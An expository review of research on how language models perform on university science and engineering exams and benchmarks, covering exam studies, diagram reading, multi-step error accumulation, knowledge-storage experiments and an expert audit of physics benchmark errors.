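Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, gathered 5,579 questions from the exams, assignments and exercises of 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Of these, 3,460 were multiple choice and 2,119 needed a written answer. The researchers asked GPT-4 each question in eight ways, and its most frequent answer was right 65.8% of the time.

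GPT-4 reached 50%, a common pass mark, in 89% of the courses on multiple choice and in 77% on written answers. However, when the prompt told it to reason step by step, its average score was higher on written answers (66.4%) than on multiple choice (63.2%). The pass rates count every course equally, including those with very few written questions. In the detailed results, GPT-4 scored below 50% on written answers in ten courses, seven of which had 12 written questions or fewer.

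Another problem with the averages is that GPT-4 marked the written answers itself. To check its marking, 28 teachers from 11 of the courses marked 3,732 answers. At about five minutes each, that is more than 300 hours of work, which explains why most studies of this kind are small. Across these answers, GPT-4's average mark differed from the teachers' by less than three points, but GPT-4 and the teachers gave the same grade to fewer than half of them. On GPT-4's own step-by-step answers, the teachers awarded 63.5% and GPT-4 awarded 70.9%. In software engineering, the figures were 62.2% and 85.9%. If GPT-4 was equally generous in the courses that teachers did not check, its written answers were a little worse than its multiple-choice ones.

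The teachers found the answers satisfactory on straightforward questions and weaker on questions that called for reasoning or analysis. Some answers listed related material without solving the problem, which reminded the teachers of students trying to pick up marks. Two education researchers also sorted 207 questions by Bloom's taxonomy, and GPT-4 did better on the lower categories than on applying and analysing. These categories are approximate, since the two researchers agreed on the exact one only 51% of the time.

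A smaller study at Tel Aviv University, *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (Gabay, Maoz and colleagues, 2025), suggests that guessing can produce the whole difference between multiple-choice and short-answer scores. It used exam questions from 2001 to 2018. GPT-4o scored 56.7% on multiple choice and 46.7% on short-answer questions, such as how a program's running time grows with its input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 61.5% and 49.3%. A blind guess on these multiple-choice questions succeeds 28% of the time on average. Correcting for chance lowers the multiple-choice scores to about 40% and 47%, no better than the short-answer scores. However, the two sets contain different questions, and the short-answer percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 30. The researchers recommend open questions for future exams because models struggle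 more with them, but they did not test the models on the 175 open questions in their own collection.

### A control course from start to finish

In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025) had ChatGPT take their whole course at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign on control systems, the theory of keeping machines such as aircraft steady. In autumn 2024 they gave the free version about 115 pieces of coursework and copied its answers with as little editing as possible. ChatGPT earned 82.24% and the class averaged 84.99%, both a B.

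| Part of the course | Share of the grade | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 20% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Exams | 50% | 89.7% | 84.8% |
| Projects | 30% | 64.3% | 81.0% |

The shares in the table are calculated from the published averages and reproduce both totals exactly. The overall result depends on the design of the course. Without the projects, ChatGPT would have scored about 90% and the class about 87%.

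On homework, ChatGPT did best on multiple choice (96.5%), followed by short programming questions (93.2%), questions with several correct options (92.1%) and numerical problems (89.3%). These scores come from the most generous set-up, in which the researchers pasted in the relevant lecture notes and let ChatGPT try again when the homework system rejected an answer. With one attempt and no notes, scores ranged from 84 to 91%. On the final exam, ChatGPT scored 97.4% on the computer-marked questions and 86.5% on the written ones. The exam contained little new material, since the computer-marked questions were homework problems with new numbers and most of the written ones were midterm problems with small changes.

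In the three projects, students program a controller, study how the system behaves and write a report. ChatGPT scored 58.5% for its code, which worked at a basic level but was weaker at fitting the parts together, handling errors and optimization. It scored 65.8% for its reports, which described methods and results reasonably well but did worse on critical analysis and justifying design choices. One report gave the controller a settling time of 2.3 seconds and an overshoot of at most 4.2%, which the researchers mark as invented. It also recommended advanced techniques that the course didn't cover.

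ChatGPT scored seven points lower on numerical problems than on multiple choice, but 26 points lower on projects than on homework. In this course, it had little trouble with questions that had a definite answer, whether they needed recall or calculation. It had more difficulty with longer work that required it to make and defend its own decisions.

### Thermodynamics, six months apart

A group at RPTU, a university in Kaiserslautern, tested models on thermodynamics twice. For *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems*, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025) wrote 13 simple problems and nine advanced ones in autumn 2024, all in text form. Each simple problem involves one change of state of a gas in a closed system. The advanced ones are slightly easier than the group's first exam.

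In one of the advanced problems, two equal streams of water start at 300 K and 1 bar, one of them from a tank 30 m above the equipment. A heater warms the lower stream, the two streams mix, a 260 W pump raises the pressure, and the water leaves at 30 m/s, 330 K and 1 bar through a nozzle with a 0.2 cm² opening. The test-taker must find the mass flow, the heat supplied, the temperature after the heater and the pressures on either side of the pump.

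The mass flow is density times area times speed, or 1,000 × 0.00002 × 30 = 0.6 kg/s. The nozzle turns pressure into speed, so the pressure before it is 1 bar plus ½ × 1,000 × 30² Pa, or 5.5 bar. The pump supplies 260 × 1,000/0.6 Pa, or 4.3 bar, of this, so the water enters it at 1.2 bar. The heat follows from an energy balance over all the equipment at once. Warming the water takes 0.6 × 4,200 × 30 = 75,600 W and accelerating it takes another 270 W, while the pump contributes 260 W and the height of the tank 88 W. The heater must supply the remaining 75.5 kW, which brings the stream passing through it to about 360 K. The formulas are all in standard textbooks, but the test-taker must decide where to draw each balance and in what order.

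The experts gave half a point for each correct step. Someone who converted square centimetres incorrectly would get the flow, the heat and the pressure before the pump wrong, but would lose only a little credit under this scheme. A grader who checked only final answers would mark three of the five results wrong.

Average scores on the simple problems ranged from 45.8% for GPT-3.5 to 88.6% for GPT-4. On the advanced problems, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 55.2%, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 scored below 50%, and GPT-3.5 gave no meaningful answers. A model's three answers to the same problem often varied in quality. Many errors began with a wrong assumption about the situation.

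In April 2025 the group gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 an exam that 90 students had taken a few days earlier. *Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics* (Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58% of the students failed and one earned an A. o3 scored above 90% in each of three runs, higher than any student. The exam was harder than the advanced problems from the autumn and, unlike them, included diagrams to read and draw. According to the abstract, o3 solved every problem correctly, but the results section mentions small faults in its graphs and one major mistake, on the thermal properties of a constant-density fluid.

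Loubet and colleagues argue that pattern learning does not help in this exam. The problems are new every year, so students cannot reproduce a solution from an old paper. Most of the points are for analysing the situation, finding the equations that apply and combining them. Few are for the numerical result, and a student could in principle get an A without doing any arithmetic. The exam was only days old, so o3 cannot have learned its solutions in training.

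The failure rate suggests that they are right about students. But a model has probably trained on far more problems than a student revises with, so a problem that is new to a class may combine pieces familiar to the model. The researchers leave open whether o3 has learned the principles or mainly benefits from having seen so many applications. Even so, the solution was nowhere in the teaching material, so the exam tested application, and the claim that language models were incapable of it at this level held for less than a year.

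### Diagrams

Models were persistently weak on diagrams in coursework. Borges and colleagues left out every question with a figure, and their test used only 43% of the material they had collected. The models' scores are therefore probably higher than they would have been on the full exams.

Culleton and Chang (2026), in *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability*, tried to isolate the effect in statics, the study of forces on bodies at rest. They had ChatGPT generate its own problems, kept 25 that covered its repertoire, and redrew them as sketches. ChatGPT-5 solved all 25 as text, 17 as sketches (68%) and 15 when the sketches had new numbers (60%). In one problem, the load on a 6 m beam rises evenly from zero at end A to 12 kN/m at end B. The total load is ½ × 6 × 12 = 36 kN, centred 4 m from A, so the supports at A and B carry 12 kN and 24 kN respectively. The text version states the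 shape of the load, but a model given the sketch has to read it from a triangle, and will swap the two answers if it misreads which end is taller.

Culleton and Chang attribute the drop mainly to multi-step reasoning, not to poor image recognition. That is hard to accept, because the text versions needed the same steps and ChatGPT got them all right. Some of the drop may come from how the questions were chosen rather than from the diagrams. The researchers set out to collect questions that ChatGPT already answered correctly, and scores on such questions tend to be lower on a second attempt.

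Physics teachers found similar faults in models' answers to Advanced Placement exams, which American school pupils take for college credit. Paul, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do AI Systems Solve AP Physics?*, tested ChatGPT 4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 on the free-response questions of two physics courses from 2015 to 2025. Three physicists marked each answer by the official scoring guidelines, and the models averaged between 82% and 92%. The models repeatedly misread diagrams and graphs, gave vectors the wrong direction, connected circuits wrongly and had trouble with the right-hand rule, which gives the direction of a magnetic force or an induced current.

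Partial credit shows how narrow some of these faults are. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) marked models' answers to problems from University College London by hand. On an electromagnetism question worth 11 marks, nearly every model released up to January 2025 scored 10. They all calculated the magnetic flux correctly but got the direction of the induced current wrong. On a circuit question that required its diagram, the 2024 models earned only 12 to 15% because they got the resistor connections wrong before applying the right laws.

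The researchers then wrote 15 problems that all depend on a diagram and gave them to four models in November and December 2025.

| Model | Mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 81% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 90% | 95% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 96% | 95% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% |

This weakness was mostly gone in the two newest models. In one mechanics problem, the diagram shows a horizontal force on a block on a slope. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes took the force to be parallel to the slope, which is more usual in textbooks, and this made the rest of their solutions wrong. A marker who saw only the final number might have blamed the models' mechanics, but they had replaced a detail they failed to read in the diagram with one they remembered.

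### How far an exam score carries

An exam has few questions, so its score depends heavily on which ones came up that year. In the study by Paul and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 71.9% on the 2017 paper of the first course and 100% on the 2021 paper. Each model's scores on that course varied from year to year with a standard deviation of 9 to 11 points. A ten-point lead on a single paper is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, and the researchers found no consistent ranking on this course. The papers and their scoring guidelines are public, so models may have trained on them. But 2017 was among the lowest-scoring years for all four models, which is evidence against memorization as the main reason for the high averages.

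Students averaged about 20.4 of 40 points (51%) on the 2025 free-response questions, according to the College Board's *AP® Physics 1 Scoring Statistics* (2025). The four models scored between 73% and 98%, so even the lowest-scoring model did far better than the average student.

The comparison between models and students isn't entirely fair to either. Dinh and colleagues point out that models have no time limit and can write long answers, which are more likely to contain something that earns a mark. The lecturers in Karlsruhe knew they were marking a model, though not which one. Students had the advantage of having studied the course. Class averages for homework and projects, which students do at home, may also reflect some help from ChatGPT.

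Exam results also come out slowly, because teachers need months to mark the answers and publish. The data structures study tested models from mid-2024, and the Advanced Placement study, from March 2026, used cheap or free versions from 2025. By then the better models were scoring close to full marks on exams like these. On the London text problems, ChatGPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all averaged between 96.6% and 100% in each subject. Europhysics News' *When the Answer Is Free* (2026), by a physicist at Durham, states that AI can solve the vast majority of problems a typical physics student meets up to the end of a master's degree. The projects were the one part of the control course where scores were well below full marks, and none of these studies has repeated them with a newer model.

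## Experiments on how models store and use knowledge

Small error rates add up over a long task, as in the earlier example of a 24-step solution. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes ten steps about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), although it would score 95% on recall questions with a single step. In general, if each of N steps fails with probability ε,

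P(all correct) = (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ e^(−εN),

a bound that *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives from the inequality log(1 − ε) ≤ −ε. To finish ten steps correctly 95% of the time, a model would need about 99.5% reliability on each.

Researchers have also found models that could state a fact but failed a question one reasoning step away from it, so accumulated errors cannot fully explain the gap between recall and application.

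### Dependent steps, checks and retries

The steps in a real solution depend on each other. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) expresses the chance of success as the product of each step's chance of succeeding given that all the earlier ones did. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured the dependence in models' written reasoning by counting the steps at which a model lost track of the current state of a problem. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Because one mistake is enough to spoil a solution, clustered errors spoil fewer solutions than the same number of scattered errors, but the effect is small. At these rates, about 47% of 24-step solutions would contain no error, compared with 45% if the same number of errors fell at random.

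Differences between problems matter more. Suppose a model gets every step right in half of the problems and gets each step right 90% of the time in the other half. Its average per step is still 95%, but its success rate over ten steps is (1 + 0.9¹⁰)/2, or 67%, compared with 60% if it had a 95% chance on every step of every problem.

Checking and retrying can help much more. If a model detects 80% of its wrong steps and retries each of those once, its reliability per step rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 98.8%, and it gets all ten steps right 89% of the time. This assumes that it never changes a correct step and that the second attempt is as reliable as the first. A second attempt may well fix an arithmetic slip, but a model that has learned the wrong formula will probably use it again.

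*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits self-correction into detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the first wrong step and producing a correct solution. A model can fail at any of these. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) had models redo low-confidence steps and found an overall improvement, but it also cites evidence that models often struggle to correct themselves without outside information. A solver's error message is outside information, which may be why Claude Opus 4.6 solved more of the OpenFOAM cases when it could run more commands.

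### Reciting a biography and answering questions about it

Testing whether a model can use a fact from its training data is hard because the test question may also be in that data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and giving each a six-sentence biography that stated their birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then trained them further on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

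When trained on one biography per person, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. They did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. A model more than five times larger, trained on every biography 1,350 times, failed in the same way. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

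Allen-Zhu and Li explained the difference with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal state at a given point in the text. In models that had seen one biography per person, the probe could not predict the employer until just before the employer's name appeared. These models had linked the employer to everything that came before it in the text (the date, the city, the university), so the person's name alone, which is all a question supplies, was not enough to retrieve it. In models that had seen five varied biographies per person, the probe could predict all six facts as soon as the person's name appeared.

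Textbook physics resembles the varied biographies, since thousands of books state Newton's laws in different words. An obscure setting in a simulation package may appear in only one manual, always in the same sentence, so it could be closer to the single biography.

### Computing with a stored fact

In a companion paper, also from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li took the models that could answer almost every direct question and asked for something slightly different. Some questions were about whether a person was born in an even month, or who was born in the later month. For others, the researchers gave each of 100 fields of study an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked the models to compare two people's fields. They trained some models to answer at once and others to write the relevant fact first, for example "October" before "Yes". These are the results after training on questions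 about 50,000 people:

| Question | Baseline guess | Answer at once | Write the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two people was born in the later month? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Which of two people has the luckier field? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is it? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The 95.3% score came from sorting only 12 months into odd and even, and the model scored just 76% with questions about 10,000 people. On questions about which fields are luckier, models that answered immediately did barely better than guessing, even after 2.5 million training examples. Training on worked examples didn't help much either, unless the model also wrote the fact down during the test. An engineering counterpart would be a model that can give the melting point of either of two alloys but guesses when asked which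 is higher.

The models were worse at searching in reverse. They could give a person's birth date but could not name the person from the date, or even from all six facts, unless some of the training text put the facts before the name. Other researchers called this the reversal curse. GPT-4 had similar trouble in 2023. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

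Allen-Zhu and Li also asked GPT-4 which of two celebrities was born earlier. It could recall 99% of the birth dates, but answered only 71.1% of the comparisons correctly for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that GPT-4 was trained on fewer examples from 1900 to 1910. Another possible reason is that approximate dates are enough to order births decades apart, but not births within the same ten years. GPT-4 could answer such questions correctly when it wrote out the facts first.

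### Linking two facts

The compositionality gap measures the same kind of failure when a question combines two facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines it as the share of examples on which a model gets both single facts right but the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues documented the gap in 2022 with encyclopedic questions for the GPT-3 family, and the 2025 paper also found it in newer models, including versions of Llama 3.

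*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) tested three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains of facts, such as *Mona Lisa* → Leonardo → Italy. The models knew nearly all the individual facts but correctly answered only 11 to 14 of the 20 combined questions, depending on the wording. When they failed, they typically stopped at the linking fact, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

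According to the studies that *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reviews, larger models are better at finding the linking fact internally but hardly better at getting from it to the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work on models' inner layers that found the linking fact present but often unused. This may be because a model processes text through its layers in sequence. If the model identifies Denmark only in the upper layers, few layers remain to look up its capital.

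Writing down the linking fact removes this obstacle, because the model then reads "Denmark" as part of its input and needs only one more fact. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) notes that the theoretical limits on two-step questions do not apply to models that are allowed to reason in writing. Reasoning models do this by default, so the early results describe models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

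The change is large but incomplete. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models easily reverse facts given in the prompt, and that reasoning models do much better on such tasks, although their accuracy still depends on how probable the correct output is as text. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes retrieved the right evidence, in the right number of steps, and still failed to connect it. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models failed up to 18% of two-step questions after answering both parts correctly. However, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt in May 2026, so such a model can clearly link many facts even though it fails in some easy cases.

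### What small trained models can show about large ones

Experiments with invented biographies establish cause and effect in a way that tests of commercial models cannot. Allen-Zhu and Li knew every sentence their models had read, so they could trace a failure to the form of the training text and then fix it by changing that text. They reproduced the main results with three model designs and with up to 50 times as much data, and found similar weaknesses in GPT-4.

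The researchers' broader claims have held up less well. They described the limits as inherent to generative language models, but the remedy they found, writing the fact down first, is now standard practice. Scientific knowledge is also more connected than the facts in their biographies. A person's employer is unrelated to their birth date, but someone who forgets the CFL condition can derive it from the scheme or remember it from any of hundreds of worked examples. Real training text describes some things in more varied ways than others, and this may help with both. When the researchers gave varied biographies to only some of the people, the models got better at questions about the others too, which suggests that a model trained on the whole internet has advantages that a model trained only on biographies lacks.

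For larger models, the most useful result is probably that they can use facts in the prompt more easily than facts they have to recall. Without writing out the sum, GPT-4 could tell whether two small numbers in a question added up to an even number, but it struggled to compare two birth years that it had to recall. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found the same kind of limit in models trained on data about 100,000 synthetic people. A model could often name someone's friend and separately give the friend's birthday, but when asked for the birthday of someone's friend, it rarely combined the two for people it had not practised on. This fits the OpenFOAM results, where tutorials raised scores without retraining. A tutorial supplies facts the model never learned and puts facts it may have learned in the prompt, where it can use them.

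### Procedures and facts in the training data

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated where models learn the methods they use to solve new calculations. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents sampled from the models' training data. For each question, they used influence functions to estimate how much each document had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. Influence functions approximate the effect of removing a document and training the model again, which would take far too much computation to do directly.

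Each model was tested on 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions in simple mathematics. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the reasoning questions, it appeared there twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, though the answers were often elsewhere in the sample. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, a partial search found documents with the result of an intermediate step, but those documents had little influence.

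The documents that influenced the models' reasoning instead showed how to do the calculation. For questions about the slope of a line between two points, they included a JavaScript function and a textbook question with the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that used different numbers, while different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures rather than looking up answers.

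This is reasonable evidence for simple mathematics, but the 5 million documents are a small part of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant, and because the pattern disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. The study also left out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and it predates most reasoning models, which get much of their skill from practice on problems after pretraining. Still, it is evidence against the suggestion by Abdaljalil and colleagues that reasoning on short science problems is mainly extended retrieval, at least for problems with similarly simple numbers and methods.

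### Defining a concept and then using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested models on concepts rather than isolated facts. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, so a few questions can expose it.

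Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each possible definition or example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. A keystone is a smallest set of questions that only a person with f = f* can answer correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after villages said to be façades with no houses behind them, if it agrees with f* on the keystone but differs from it elsewhere. An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of a model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's.

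Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that define a concept correctly can also apply it. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to decide whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

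| Task, after a correct definition | Published "potemkin rate" | Answers actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 55% | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 40% | 40% |
| Edit an example | 40% | 40% |

The columns differ in the first row because random guessing gets half of the classification questions right, and Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that guessing would give a rate of 100%. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the doubling for inflating the numbers. This is a fair criticism of the presentation, but doubling is the usual correction for chance with two options. The post also halves the other two columns, which makes the models look better than they were, since Mancoridis and colleagues scaled only the classification scores.

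The post's other objections are stronger. Nobody gave the same tasks to people, so the study does not show that a person who can define a concept would do better. People also memorise definitions they cannot use. For example, some physics students could state Newton's third law without understanding it, so a definition is a poor keystone even for humans. Mancoridis and colleagues tried longer keystones that added correct classifications, but these raised performance only modestly. However, they seem to have counted a concept as understood only if the model got all ten further questions right. A model that answers each question correctly 95% of the time would fail that test 40% of the time.

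Some of the answer keys also rest on judgement. For the psychological biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 submissions to a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, so an error there may be a disagreement with the scientist. Even the post's writer accepts that the results are some evidence of poor generalisation, and guesses that people would not fail 20 to 30% of the time.

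Reasoning training did not clearly help, since DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 at producing examples and worse at editing them. But reasoning training did make models more consistent. When researchers asked models whether examples they had just written fitted the concept, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 about 7%, DeepSeek-R1 2% and o3-mini under 2%.

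A broader automated test started from MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions, answered them, and then graded its own answers, including some it had deliberately made slightly wrong. Its grades were wrong 31% of the time, which Mancoridis and colleagues double to 62% and call a lower bound on potemkin understanding. That bound is doubtful. In their printed example, Claude correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected the answer, but it could have just miscounted generations. The test also counts a failure when a model tries to write a wrong answer, produces a right one, and then accepts it.

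None of the concepts comes from the natural sciences or engineering, so the rates give little evidence about the size of the gap in those fields. The design would transfer easily, though. For example, a model could state the CFL condition, then judge whether given simulations satisfy it, set up one that does, and repair one that does not.

### Combining knowledge from several sciences

In *XDomainBench*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can combine knowledge across sciences, as someone designing a material must consider chemistry, physics and cost together. They built 8,598 conversations covering 20 fields. Each conversation draws on one to four fields and consists of several linked questions, so an early mistake can affect later answers. The questions are multiple choice, factual, reasoning or code. Language models wrote the questions, three models answered each one,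 and the researchers deleted those on which the answers differed widely.

A conversation counts as a success if the share of correct answers exceeds a set threshold. These are the average success rates on questions with a fixed answer:

| Fields combined | Six large models | Six small models | Two mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.7% | 32.3% | 82.1% |
| 2 | 28.1% | 25.0% | 48.8% |
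| 3 | 26.7% | 25.9% | 50.2% |
| 4 | 27.1% | 25.9% | 42.0% |

Large models' success rates fell 10.6 points when a second field was added and hardly fell after that, so they do not support Gong and colleagues' claim that the collapse accelerates as the number of fields grows. A finer measure, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer, fell steadily from 28.8% to 18.2%. Scores from a model grader fell similarly, from 37.1% to 26.8%, so the downward trend probably does not come from word matching alone.

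The comparison between models is much less believable. Qwen3-Next-80B and Mixtral-8x7B, in the last column, use only part of their network for each piece of text, and Gong and colleagues credit this design for the models' high scores. But Mixtral dates from 2023, and it succeeded in 74.6% of single-field conversations, against 42.5% for GPT-5.2. Mixtral's answers contained 56% of the reference words, but its F1 score, which also penalises surplus words, was only 22%. It seems to have scored well by writing long answers that happened to include the right words.

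The benchmark also doesn't distinguish between missing facts and failures to combine known facts. Gong and colleagues found lower accuracy on the opening questions of mixed conversations than on those of single-field ones. Earlier mistakes couldn't have caused this difference, but their difficulty ratings rose with the number of fields, so the mixed questions may have been harder. The models also had no search or other tools. A study of the compositionality gap would first test each fact separately and count only the questions for which the model knew all of them. XDomainBench has no such step, so some of its failures may be due to gaps in knowledge.

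## Experts re-marking the hard science benchmarks

By the summer of 2026, the best models were close to full marks on many university exams but still did badly on the hardest published science tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47% on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam and 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. These scores did not fit the experience of physicists who used such models at work, or the models' recent successes with open problems in mathematics. In September, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), most of them at Yale University, reported in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that the tests were mostly to blame. They had physicists go through the questions one by one.

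### Six physics tests and three kinds of error

Three of the six tests draw mainly on existing exercises and exams, which models may have seen in training: UGPhysics (undergraduate physics), PHYBench (up to Physics Olympiad level) and PRISM-Physics (advanced problems). Specialists wrote new questions for the other three. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a graduate-level test of many subjects. CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions on condensed matter theory, which covers materials such as magnets and superconductors, and CritPt has 70 challenges from most areas of current physics research. Every question has a definite final answer, and the audit left out questions with images.

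Faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed questions from their own fields and gave each case one of three labels. A benchmark error means the question or its reference answer is defective, for instance because the question omits an assumption that the answer depends on. A grader error means the question and reference are sound, but the automatic grader rejected a correct answer. A model error means the question is sound and the model got it wrong. If the question is defective, a wrong answer is labeled a benchmark error and does not count against the model.

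On HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, the reviewers looked only at the 250 questions, out of 502, on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. The model had up to five attempts at each question on the first two tests and one on the other two. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the original graders' marks for individual questions were not available, so the team reviewed questions regardless of how the model had done. It covered all of CMT-Benchmark but only 56 of CritPt's 70 challenges, because it did not have enough specialists.

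| Test | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 of 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| Total | 356 | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Of the 308 errors, 63% were benchmark errors, 31% grader errors and 6% model errors. This total mixes two kinds of count, because on CritPt and CMT-Benchmark a benchmark error is a defective question, whether or not the model failed it. Before any repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol matched the reference answer at least once in four attempts on 36 of the 50 CMT-Benchmark questions. Only 20 of the 50 were free of defects, so at least 16 of those 36 questions were defective. The 250 rejections on the other four tests are a cleaner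 sample, with 57% benchmark errors, 38% grader errors and 5% model errors.

### Correct answers that graders rejected

In one PHYBench question, three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball rests on top. Each ball has weight P, and the test-taker must find the tension T in the rope.

The centres of the four balls form a regular tetrahedron, and the angle between its sloping edges and the vertical has cosine √(2/3). If each lower ball pushes on the top one with force N, then 3N√(2/3) = P, so N = P/√6. The horizontal part of this force, N/√3 = P/(3√2), pushes each lower ball outwards. The rope pulls each lower ball inwards in two directions 60° apart, with a combined force of √3 T. These forces balance, so T = P/(3√6).

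GPT-5.6-Sol gave this answer. The reference answer is √6P/18, or about 0.136P, which is the model's fraction with top and bottom multiplied by √6. PHYBench's grader compares the form of the two expressions by their "edit distance", and it gave the model zero.

A four-part problem in PRISM-Physics asks how a diver slows down under water. The grader gave the model's answers no credit, although they differed from the reference only in trivial ways, such as writing (bV₀/m)t instead of bV₀t/m. Both tests use rule-based graders, which made 88 of the 95 grader errors. Graders that use a language model, wholly or as a backup, made only seven, but they had fewer chances to err because they marked fewer of the rejected answers to sound questions.

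### Questions without a correct reference answer

Challenge 44 in CritPt is about the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical magnet in which the direction of the bond between neighbouring spins determines which spin component couples them. The task is to find the number of ground states and their energy to three decimal places, with all three interaction strengths set to 1. The original wording left unclear whether the strengths multiply products of Pauli matrices, σσ, or products of spin operators, SS. Physicists use both conventions. Since S = σ/2, the energy with SS is a quarter of the energy with σσ, so someone who solves the problem correctly in the wrong convention gets the right number of ground states but the wrong energy. The reviewer repaired the question by writing out the full formula with Pauli matrices.

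Other reference answers were wrong. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the θs are angles between stars as an observer sees them. The reference answer is −√2, but a cosine never exceeds 1, so the ratio cannot be negative. The model's answer, 2 − √2, is correct. A UGPhysics question asks whether a particle on a spring can return to its equilibrium position sooner with less than the critical amount of friction. The reference answer is no, but a lightly damped particle can reach that position sooner, although it then overshoots.

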